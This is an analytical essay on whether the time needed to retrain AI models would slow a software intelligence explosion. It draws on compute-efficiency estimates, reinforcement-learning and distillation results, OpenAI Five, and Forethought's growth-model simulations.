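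Software progress may also depend on the supply of chips. Researchers led by Gundlach compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If such scale effects explain much of the measured software progress, as Ho suspects, that progress would slow when growth in training compute does. But these runs were tiny, and Ho thinks better training data also explain much of the recent progress, which continued although training compute grew little.

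### The same model one year later

Suppose a training run takes 90 days, and the developer trains an equally capable model a year later. If training efficiency has tripled, the new run needs a third of the FLOP and takes 30 days on the same chips. If the developer's fleet has also quadrupled, as OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025, and the cluster used for the run has grown in proportion, the run takes 7.5 days.

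| Gain in training efficiency over the year | Run length on the same chips | Run length with four times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 45 days | 11 days |
| 3 times | 30 days | 7.5 days |
| 10 times | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 60 times | 1.5 days | 9 hours |

The shortest times are unrealistic, because the work stops dividing well across more chips long before a frontier run is cut to hours. The longer ones are plausible, and older models provide examples. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take less than two hours on Colossus, purely because it has more and better chips. Ho estimates the effect of better methods by comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model trained with about as much compute. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the comparison implies that training became two to five times as efficient each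 year.

So the third premise is false for a model of fixed capability if the developer has a year to improve its chips and methods. Developers have usually used these improvements to train larger models instead.

Competition gives developers a reason to keep training runs long. Suppose that two developers release models on the same day, one after a 90-day run and the other after a 30-day run, and that efficiency triples and chip fleets quadruple each year. The second developer trains for a third of the time but starts 60 days later, when more chips and better methods give it 1.5 times as much effective compute per day. Its model is therefore trained with half as much effective compute as its rival's, which at this rate of growth puts it a little over three months behind. In return, its cluster is free for 60 more days to run experiments or serve paying customers.

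## Improving a model without retraining it from scratch

A developer can release a better model without pretraining a new one. It can give an existing base model more reinforcement learning, continue its pretraining, enlarge the network, train it on another model's outputs, run it faster, or improve the software and instructions around it. The first premise of the bottleneck argument, that a much better model needs a new training run from scratch, is true only if these methods soon stop working. Reinforcement learning has produced the largest measured gains.

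### More reinforcement learning on the same base model

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then developed the methods behind reasoning models, which made tripling post-training compute help at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could now get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training matches the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

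The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies between tests. Taken at face value, it gives a rough estimate of how much capability developers added without a larger base model. A tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth in frontier training compute at the usual rate. OpenAI's perplexity scores also suggest gains of this kind. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so most of what made it better probably came after pretraining.

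Improving a model without retraining it from scratch is slower when the base model is large. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because experiments on a bigger one would have taken too much time and compute, and because OpenAI did not have enough good training problems.

Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning with a base model that had never seen an example of written reasoning. The model's scores kept rising over thousands of steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 2,000 steps to 4,000 would raise scores only about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

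Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how this curve depends on the base model, since repeating such experiments at frontier scale would cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same amount to a model's score. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each increase. A language model of 1 billion weights, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, behaved the same way.

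The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the compute budget. For a chess model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. At small budgets, the weak base model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve, while at larger ones, extra pretraining helped less and less.

Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles a model solved in a single attempt. But in the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts barely changed and sometimes fell. So the training mostly taught these models to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. On hard puzzles, it also strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, although it strengthened some wrong moves too. The largest pretraining runs in these experiments used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Grok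 4 used nearly eight million times as much, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to frontier models.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes

Reinforcement learning costs more per token than pretraining, because the model has to write the text before it can learn from it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts the cost into the number of pretraining tokens that would take the same compute:

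T = 5/3 × N × r × L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each, and L is the length of an attempt in tokens. The factor of 5/3 comes from using about ten FLOP per weight per token, compared with six for pretraining.

Microsoft's model learns from at most 12,000 attempts in each step. If we guess that an attempt averages 20,000 tokens and the run lasts 5,000 steps, the model learns from up to 1.2 trillion tokens, which takes as much compute as pretraining on 2 trillion. Training three specialists for that long would take as much compute as pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, compared with 33.55 trillion for pretraining and its continuation. The attempts that Microsoft generates but discards would add to the total.

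| Case | Post-training share of training compute |
|---|---|
| Typical language model before September 2024, according to Epoch AI | about 1% |
| Reasoning model in Epoch AI's illustration | about 9% |
| MAI-Thinking-1, rough estimate from the formula | about 15% |
| Best split for a small chess model, from the smallest to the largest budget | 5% to 32% |

Generating attempts takes a larger share of chip time than of arithmetic. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 chips to generate attempts and only 768 to train the model on them. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic that training on it takes, so the generating chips must have run much further below their peak speed than the training chips. Discarded attempts explain part of the difference.

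Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 80%, and the next multiplies it by 5.5. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected this growth to last little more than another year. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, which it estimated had used slightly less than Grok 4. The estimate of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction.

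### Continuing pretraining from a saved checkpoint

A developer can load a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and continue training on new text, usually with smaller adjustments to the weights so that the model keeps what it has learned. Microsoft did this in two stages, which it calls mid-training. The new text contained more science, mathematics and code, and the longest passage the model could read at once grew from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000.

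| Stage | Tokens | Chips | Time at the speed of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 trillion | 8,192 | about 21 days |
| First continuation | 3.4 trillion | 8,192 | about 2.4 days |
| Second continuation | 0.15 trillion | 4,096 | about 5 hours |

Longer passages need more computation per token, so the continuations probably took somewhat longer than this. Even so, a developer can change what a model is good at in days.

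The gains depend on having text the model hasn't already learned. Microsoft checked how much of the model's improvement on each source came from tokens it predicted with near certainty, which can mean it had memorised them. It then limited how often the model trained on those sources. Continued training can also damage old skills. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* describes using a fifth of the continued training for easier problems to prevent this.

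A developer can use the original training run to prepare a model for later training. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the model's weights about a hundredfold by the end of pretraining. Microsoft shrank them only tenfold because this gave better results after reinforcement learning.

Continued training doesn't fix an outdated design. Microsoft improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.69 between the second and fifth versions of its design, partly by raising the number of experts from 192 to 512. A developer that stayed with the second version would therefore need 69% more compute to match the fifth. The extra compute is small compared with the tenfold gain from post-training, but it grows with every improvement that the old network can't use.

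### Enlarging a trained network, and the case of OpenAI Five

Developers can sometimes convert an old network to a new design, aiming to leave its behaviour unchanged at first. For example, engineers can add units to a layer and set their output weights to zero. The larger network then gives the same answers as the old one until further training puts the new units to use. The conversion takes little compute but careful engineering, and the larger network needs more compute to train and run.

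The best-documented example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team kept training one network from June 2018 to April 2019 while changing the rewards, the inputs, the network's size and the version of the game. The team called each adaptation of the network "surgery". More than twenty surgeries succeeded, about one every two weeks, and many others failed. The network trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

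A model trained this way beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI reported that it won 99.9% of games against the version from about six weeks into training.

The team then trained a new network from scratch with the final design, a run it called Rerun.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Training time | 180 days over ten months | about two months |
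| Conversions | more than 20 | none |
| Result | beat the world champions | won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

The paper also dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but two months fits the compute better. Finishing in 25 days would have required more computing power than OpenAI Five used on average, but Rerun used about as many machines as OpenAI Five did at its smallest.

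The old network, which was never restarted from scratch, levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, and Rerun was still improving when the team stopped it. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the old network had trained while the game's rules changed and the team experimented with its settings.

Restarting after every change would have been worse, since Berner and colleagues calculate that twenty new two-month runs would have taken 40 months. When the game's publisher released a new version shortly before the championship match, the team switched to it with eight days left. A two-month run would not have finished in time. The team also could not have trained Rerun at the outset, because the final design came from what it learned during those ten months.

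A developer can also do both, by modifying the working model while a second cluster trains a clean successor. Five clean runs in ten months would have roughly doubled the project's compute. An AI company in the same position could use the working model for research while continuing to improve it, then replace it whenever a better base model was ready. The compute bottleneck would then delay the successor without stopping improvements to the older model.

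The comparison between OpenAI Five and language models has limits. OpenAI Five had only 159 million weights, and it learned by playing against itself, so it needed no collection of human text. Its designers also had to adapt it to changes in the game, while a language-model developer can choose when to change a model's design. Microsoft pretrained its base model from scratch but kept the progress earlier models had made in reinforcement learning.

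### Distillation

Microsoft preserved that progress through distillation. It collected the reasoning that earlier models had written during reinforcement learning, kept the successful attempts, and trained the new base model to imitate them. About a million examples were enough for the new model to match the old one. Reinforcement learning continued from there.

This takes very little compute. Even if every example were the maximum 128,000 tokens long, a million examples would total about 0.13 trillion tokens. That is less than half a percent of the pretraining run, or about two hours on the same cluster. Microsoft also didn't have to generate the examples again, because they already existed.

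Developers therefore don't have to repeat all of the old model's reinforcement learning when they train a new base model. This shortens the retraining cycle, but pretraining takes just as long.

Microsoft also used distillation to combine its three specialists. It trained one model on their outputs in four passes and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. When that round contained too few science and programming problems, the model's performance on complex tasks slowly declined.

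Distillation mainly reproduces what a stronger model can already do, so it can't replace the work that made the stronger model. Microsoft found that too many examples could narrow the new model's range of answers and leave it less to explore in later training. Examples from only the final version of the old model also gave worse results than a mix from several strong versions. The company avoided using other developers' models as teachers because it believes imitated abilities are a weaker basis for long reinforcement learning runs.

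### Faster inference, tools and prompts

Inference means running a trained model. Making it faster leaves the weights unchanged, but lets the developer run more copies, give each one longer to reason, or try a problem several times and keep the best answer. These gains can come from better software or new chips. Microsoft reports that its MAIA-200 chips generate over 40% more tokens than Nvidia's Grace Blackwells for the same electrical power.

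Extra attempts at a problem help only if something can identify the correct attempt, such as a test that runs the code. They also don't help with problems the model never gets right.

Faster inference also speeds up reinforcement learning. If the 4,096 chips that generate text in Microsoft's largest job worked twice as fast, the developer could rebalance the cluster and run the job about 1.7 times as fast. Even if generating text took no time, the job would run only about six times as fast, because the learning would still take time.

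Adding tools or changing prompts requires no training. A developer can connect a model to a search engine or code editor, or instruct it to plan and check its work, and test the result within days. Microsoft used a prompt to get its first base model to reason before answering, then trained later versions to do this without the prompt.

Few published results separate the software's contribution from the model's. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra: A new generation of intelligence* (2026) reports that Astra, with improved software for controlling a computer, completes tasks on websites 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the older software, a figure that combines both improvements.

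According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. On this view, better tools can reveal abilities the model already has, but their benefit is soon limited by what it never learned.

### Problems and data that still teach the model

Further training depends on material the model can still learn from. In reinforcement learning, a problem that the model always solves or never solves is of little use, because the attempts don't show which choices were better. Microsoft first generates 16 attempts at each problem and keeps the problem only if 5% to 80% succeed. It then generates 128 attempts and trains on the problem only if 10% to 80% succeed. As the model improves, more of the old problems become too easy, and the developer has to supply harder ones.

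Microsoft assembled more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, about 550,000 of them in the most difficult part of the collection, and another 160,000 from programming competitions. For software engineering, it began with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub. Only 4.87 million of these had been accepted, were small, included tests and were linked to a description of the problem they solved. An AI agent then tried to build a working test environment for each one, and Microsoft discarded the changes for which it failed.

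Repeating the same material isn't a good substitute for new material. In small tests with Dota 2, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from learning to play competently. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against the latest version of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, an advantage that language models usually lack.

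Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more examples of a familiar kind, higher-quality examples, or examples of skills its data doesn't cover. Coverage matters most for a developer that wants its model to do AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less material that shows how a good researcher chooses experiments. Forethought also notes that reinforcement learning on one kind of task still transfers poorly to others, so the developer may have to build training problems for most parts of the job.

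Microsoft found that adding science and mathematics problems improved the model's work as a programming agent, but practice at programming tasks had no effect on its science and mathematics. Training on a narrow task can also give a false impression of progress. On a test that requires finding and copying passages in long texts, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60%, compared with 95% for the best models. After training on only 1,000 artificial examples, a much smaller model from the same family scored over 90%. Microsoft had no evidence that this training improved the model more generally, so it stopped prioritising the test.

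High-quality data may become harder to get as models become more skilled than people. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate a skill, or ask a model to rebuild software that people wrote. Once a model is better than the best experts, it has to generate better examples itself, which takes compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because people and models can often set a hard problem and check the answer more easily than they can solve it.

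If AI research moves quickly, a fixed base model will also lack knowledge of new methods. It learned current methods from millions of human-written articles and programs, but a newly invented method won't have been written about this way. Forethought expects developers to need a large and varied set of artificial examples to teach a new method, because current models learn poorly from a few documents. Developers could add these examples through continued training instead of training a new base model, which would need them too.

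### Whether the gains run out on a fixed base model

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a base model. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that base models could solve at least as many problems as their trained versions, given enough attempts. That suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable. They also cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning can combine pretrained skills into new ones. The chess results support each finding at different levels of puzzle difficulty.

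One reason to expect the gains from post-training to run out is that, if each equal improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last, post-training soon needs more compute than pretraining did. The chess models also gained more from reinforcement learning when their base models were better, so a developer that keeps an old base model needs more compute for each improvement than a rival with a new one. OpenAI's return to better base models in 2026, after years with little change in perplexity, suggests that it reached a similar conclusion, though it may also just have had more chips by then.

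Those who expect progress to continue can point to how long it has already lasted. If Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's perplexity chart correctly, post-training accounted for most of the company's progress until late 2025. Microsoft's scores were still rising after thousands of training steps. OpenAI Five improved for ten months on a single network, and the team saw its final weakness only when they trained a replacement.

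Both views fit the evidence if the question is how long developers can keep improving the same base model. At recent rates of progress, they can make large improvements for about a year, which contradicts the first premise for that period. There is much less reason to expect several years of progress from the same model, especially if it has to compete with newer ones.

Faster research would not increase that year's worth of gains proportionally, because reinforcement learning also needs chips. If AI researchers found better training methods ten times as fast, a developer might use up the gains that need little compute in a month or two and then be limited by compute again. But by then, pretraining a new base model might add little to the total cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining costs $20 million. If post-training grew to $200 million, repeating the pretraining would raise the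 total by only 9%, and distillation could transfer much of what the old model had learned to the new one.

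## Whether retraining would stop or slow an intelligence explosion

A developer can keep improving one base model for about a year, so some research gains take effect without new pretraining. This conflicts with the fourth premise of the bottleneck argument, that gains cannot speed up further research until developers train them into a model. To test how much this premise matters, Davidson asks in a 2025 note for Forethought whether progress would still accelerate if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips and every improvement had to go through training.

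He concludes that an intelligence explosion would still happen despite retraining, but more slowly. In a simple theoretical analysis, acceleration takes about 20% longer, while in a simulation the whole explosion takes about three times as long. The results differ mainly because he assumes different training run lengths in each when the explosion begins.

### How software progress speeds itself up

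Davidson uses a standard economic model of innovation, called semi-endogenous growth, in which progress depends on research effort and ideas get harder to find as technology improves. He and Tom Houlden set out the equations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Let S be the level of AI software, L the thinking work that goes into improving it, and C the compute available for experiments. Software then grows at the rate

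g = constant × (L^α × C^(1 − α))^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent α sets the weight of labour relative to experiments. If λ is below 1, adding researchers in parallel helps less than proportionally because they get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does the research, better software provides more labour from the same chips, so L rises in proportion to S. C stays fixed, and the equation reduces to

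g = constant × S^(λα − β)

Two other quantities are easier to estimate from evidence. The first, p = λα, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labour doubles overnight. The other, r = λα/β, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Since λα − β equals p × (1 − 1/r), the pace of progress doubles after N doublings of software, where

N = 1 / [p × (1 − 1/r)]

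Software growth accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. When p is 1, the formula becomes N = r/(r − 1).

With Forethought's median p of 0.3 and an r of 2.5, N is 5.6, which Davidson rounds to five. But 2.5 is roughly the median only among the cases in which progress accelerates. The median over all cases is 1.2, which gives an N of 20. Davidson and Houlden reach that 1.2 through a series of adjustments:

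| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for the training efficiency of image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training, tools and prompts | 4 |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware, which had kept opening up new ideas | 1.7 |
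| Allow for returns that shrink as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so whether r is above 1 is a matter of judgement. Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%. If r is below 1, a software intelligence explosion would not happen even if retraining took no time.

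### One extra doubling

Retraining adds time to each development cycle. When Davidson wrote his note, a leading training run took about three months and frontier models came out one to two years apart. Suppose a 12-month cycle consists of nine months of research followed by three of training. If research becomes ten times as fast, the cycle takes 3.9 months, about a third as long. Even instant research would leave the three months of training, so the cycle could be at most four times as fast.

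To go faster, the developer must also shorten training, which it can do with software progress. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle requires halving both the research step and the training run. If N is five, five doublings of software halve the research step. A sixth halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model, so the run takes half as long. Doubling the pace therefore takes N + 1 doublings of software instead of N.

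How much the extra doubling slows an explosion depends on how fast progress would otherwise have accelerated. If the first doubling of software takes one month and the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into 1/(1 − 2^(−1/N)) months. Software cannot improve without limit, but this total is a convenient measure of how long an explosion lasts. The table applies the formula.

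| N without retraining | N with retraining | Months without retraining | Months with retraining | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 20 | 21 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 5% |

Davidson's 20% figure therefore holds for his median case. Retraining matters most in the extreme scenarios, where a single doubling of software is enough to double the pace of progress.

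Davidson and Houlden later built the extra doubling into the model behind Forethought's forecast, which draws thousands of combinations of parameters at random and counts how often progress becomes very fast. It made almost no difference:

| Outcome | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress within 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years of AI progress within 4 months | 41% | 41% |
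| At least 10 years of AI progress within 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years of AI progress within 4 months | 12% | 14% |

One reason the probabilities do not fall is that developers can lengthen their runs again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler too. The remaining differences are too small to interpret, and Davidson and Houlden advise readers to trust at most one significant figure.

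This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra doubling affects only how the pace changes after the explosion has started, and the starting pace is a separate assumption. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, measured in extra parallel labour, and suppose that automating AI research makes this eight times as fast. Software would then double every 11 days, or about nine times during a single 100-day training run, and the model in training could use few of those gains. They write that their estimate of the starting pace already allows for retraining, but none of the methods they list measures retraining time separately. Their median of eight is lower than most of those methods suggest, which leaves some room for retraining time.

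### A simulation that starts with a 100-day run

Davidson's simulation starts with an AI that can do all AI research and has just finished a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, about a hundred times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The developer then uses half of the same compute to look for better algorithms and the other half to continue training the model with the newest algorithms found. The AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to the effective compute used to train it.

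At first the extra training makes little difference next to the 100 days already completed. In 60 days, half of the compute performs 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Better algorithms make that worth about twice as much, which raises the model's effective compute by 60%. The gain then builds on itself:

| Days since the start | Effective training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1 times |
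| 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 times |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 13 times |

Davidson's text says that effective compute has risen a hundredfold after 200 days, but his own table gives 13-fold.

He compares this with a version in which every new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive, as a better prompt or tool would. The version without retraining drops the fourth premise, and the version with retraining assumes it holds for every kind of improvement. Both start at the same speed. When N is three, software would double in 35 days if the AI researchers never improved. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite.

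| N | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Progress keeps accelerating in every case, so retraining does not stop the intelligence explosion. It makes the explosion last three to three and a half times as long after a 100-day training run, and two to two and a half times as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion shorter than ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or gains that need no retraining turn out to be large.

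The table's values of N are r/(r − 1) for r = 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3. This formula assumes that p is 1, so doubling AI labour doubles the speed of research even if the compute for experiments does not grow. Davidson and Houlden's later estimate of 0.3 for p would make every explosion in the table slower, with or without retraining.

### Why the two results differ

The theoretical analysis assumes that training runs get shorter in proportion as progress speeds up. The simulation starts when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but its first run lasts 100 days. Under the theory's assumption, runs would last only about 10 days by then.

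A simple simulation can check this. R is cumulative research and E is the effective compute in the model, and both start at 1. Software efficiency is R^r, where r is 1.5, which corresponds to an N of three. Time is in days.

With retraining: dE/dt = R^r / 200 and dR/dt = E / 60

Without retraining: dR/dt = R^r / 60

The 200 is the number of days that half of the compute needs to repeat the original 100-day run. It would be 60 if the original run took 30 days, and 20 if it took 10. Solving the equations gives slightly shorter times than Davidson's spreadsheets, which advance time in steps, but the pattern is the same.

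| First run | Davidson's simulation | The equations |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 5 months | 3.9 months |
| 100 days | 16 months | 14.9 months |
| 30 days | 10 months | 8.7 months |
| 10 days | not reported | 5.3 months |

With a 10-day first run, retraining lengthens the explosion by about a third. The theory gives almost the same increase for these parameters when it starts from the same run length, since moving from three doublings to four adds 30%.

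Davidson reaches the same conclusion qualitatively. Retraining will cause little delay if developers automate AI research gradually, because they will shorten their training runs along the way, but it will cause a large delay if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take several months. Developers have a reason to shorten runs in advance, because under Epoch AI's formula the longest sensible run gets shorter as progress speeds up. But there is little public evidence that they had begun to do so by late 2026.

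### Starting each model from scratch

Davidson's simulation assumes, in the developer's favor, that the AI model keeps everything it learned in its first training run and that new training adds to it. The bottleneck argument concerns new designs that do not fit the old weights, so the developer has to train from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, built a version of the simulation with retraining from scratch, but does not report its results.

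For a rough estimate under the same assumptions, suppose the developer uses the whole cluster for research, then for a complete new training run with the best algorithms found so far, and repeats the cycle. At the start, cumulative research doubles in 30 days if all the compute goes into it. Assume again that r is 1.5, and that each new model has four times the effective compute of the last, which is close to the fastest schedule of this kind.

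| Generation | Days of research | Days of training | Effective compute, compared with the starting model | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 66 | 4 times | 136 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 16 times | 236 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 64 times | 313 |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 1,024 times | 415 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 16,384 times | 473 |

The sequence would end after about 18 months, compared with 16 in Davidson's continuous version. Losing the old weights causes little delay here, because a model trained with much better algorithms soon overtakes one that keeps a lot of training done with older algorithms. The calculation includes only research and pretraining, so real cycles would take longer.

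### What the models leave out

Davidson's results require training to divide well across chips, which is already difficult in a frontier run of 11 days. In the schedule above, runs take longer than 11 days until effective compute has grown more than 16,000-fold. Limits on parallel work would therefore have little effect on the first year of such an explosion but would lengthen its final months.

Stages that don't get shorter, such as post-training and safety tests, are a bigger problem. If they take a month for every model, new generations cannot arrive more than once a month, however short the training run becomes.

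Even if the retraining cycle never gets shorter, the growth model predicts that progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1. A better model does more research in the next cycle, and its successor's effective compute scales roughly as the r-th power of its own, so each jump between generations is larger than the last. With an r of 1.5, a tenfold improvement is followed by one of about 32-fold and then one of about 180-fold. With an r of 1.2, the sequence is 10, 16 and 28. This holds only while software is far from its limits and recent research outweighs everything done before. It also requires a developer to combine many new ideas in one very large jump, without having trained any model in between to see whether they work together. It is reasonable to doubt that this is possible, and if developers can manage only smaller jumps, fixed cycles do cap the pace.

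Davidson's simulation is also too slow because the version with retraining counts no gains from post-training, prompts, tools or faster inference. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an analysis which found that a single improvement of this kind often helps as much in a particular domain as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. His results of 5 and 16 months are therefore the ends of a range, and the actual time depends on how much of software progress takes effect without a new base model.

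He also assumes that doubling a model's effective compute doubles its productivity as a researcher. Forethought's later paper estimates that productivity would double about twice, because a more capable model is worth more than running twice as many copies of the old one. That estimate is speculative, since it comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. However, Forethought also expects data limits, which would make future gains harder to achieve.

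Davidson's theoretical analysis also treats research and training as consecutive steps. In practice, developers continue their research during a training run, which shortens the cycle. However, the assumption that training is the shorter step has become less plausible. OpenAI's two probable new base models of 2026 came out 133 days apart, so a three-month training run would take up about two-thirds of that time.

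### Training delays in other forecasts

Few forecasts of fast AI progress have treated retraining as carefully as Davidson did. His own earlier model, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from readily performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Its formula for effective compute has no term for the delay between discovering a better algorithm and using it in a trained model.

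The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, left the retraining delay out of its model until 2026. The model estimates when AI will fully automate coding and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, a period forecasters call takeoff. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the model now simulates the leading developer's training run, because developers have to train an AI model before it benefits from new algorithms. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

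One of the forecasters reasoned that if the group had overlooked retraining, it might also have overlooked other steps that have to happen in sequence. He therefore gives a 25% chance that such steps would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. His colleague Eli Lifland adjusts his own forecast toward a shorter takeoff, because the forecasting model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. More chips would shorten training runs, so the model may overstate the retraining delay in a long takeoff.

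AI Futures Project's best-known work, the 2025 story *AI 2027*, has a chapter set in January 2027 titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". A model that never finishes training is close to Davidson's continuous version, in which new runs don't interrupt progress. Forethought estimates that the accompanying forecast has about six years of AI progress happening in the eight months after AI surpasses the best human programmers, and gives a roughly 20% chance to an explosion faster than that. At the recent rate, six years of progress is a millionfold gain in effective compute. In Davidson's simulation with a 100-day first run and an N of three, a gain of that size takes more than a year. To match the pace of *AI 2027*, a developer would need shorter runs, a lower N or large gains that need no retraining.

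### Scarce compute for experiments

Eth and Davidson name retraining and a shortage of compute for experiments as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Retraining delays the use of ideas that researchers already have, while the compute shortage slows the discovery of new ones. There is a good case that the compute shortage would limit progress first.

Automating AI research adds labour but not chips. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. Each unit of labour then has a 900th of the compute to test its ideas on. Faster thinking does not shorten an experiment that has to train a model for ten days. Developers also cannot rely on small experiments alone, because Microsoft AI found that improvements that look good in small models often shrink in larger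 ones. Spending estimates also suggest that research needs a lot of compute beyond final training runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's estimated research compute spending in 2024.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can stand in for compute. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Forethought's model sets it to 1, which means that more labour always helps, whatever the shortage of chips. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this is an important assumption. At a σ below 1, labour and compute are complements, and beyond some point extra researchers have almost nothing to do. With equal weights on both, a standard formula gives the total research input after labour rises 900-fold and compute stays the same:

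| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research input with 900 times the labour | Highest possible with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | no limit |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Forethought calculates a 15-fold speed-up for a σ of 1, after allowing for extra copies getting in each other's way. If σ were 0.5, fully automating AI research would at most double the pace of software progress, and better AI researchers could not raise it much further.

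According to Forethought, Erdil and his co-author Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last for more than a tenfold gain in algorithms. The question is hard to settle from the historical record because developers' compute and research staff grew together, so either could have caused the progress.

One reply relies on researchers' estimates about their own work. The AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute, and the typical answer was 40%. Forethought's model implies a somewhat larger slowdown, of about half, for the same cut. The forecasters used such answers to derive a 21-fold speed-up from full automation. But answers about a tenfold cut may not hold when compute per unit of labour falls 900-fold.

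Another reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. AI systems could choose more promising ideas, find bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. The AI Futures Project's update reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions, on tasks with checkable answers. Choosing well reduces the number of experiments each discovery needs, but some are still necessary.

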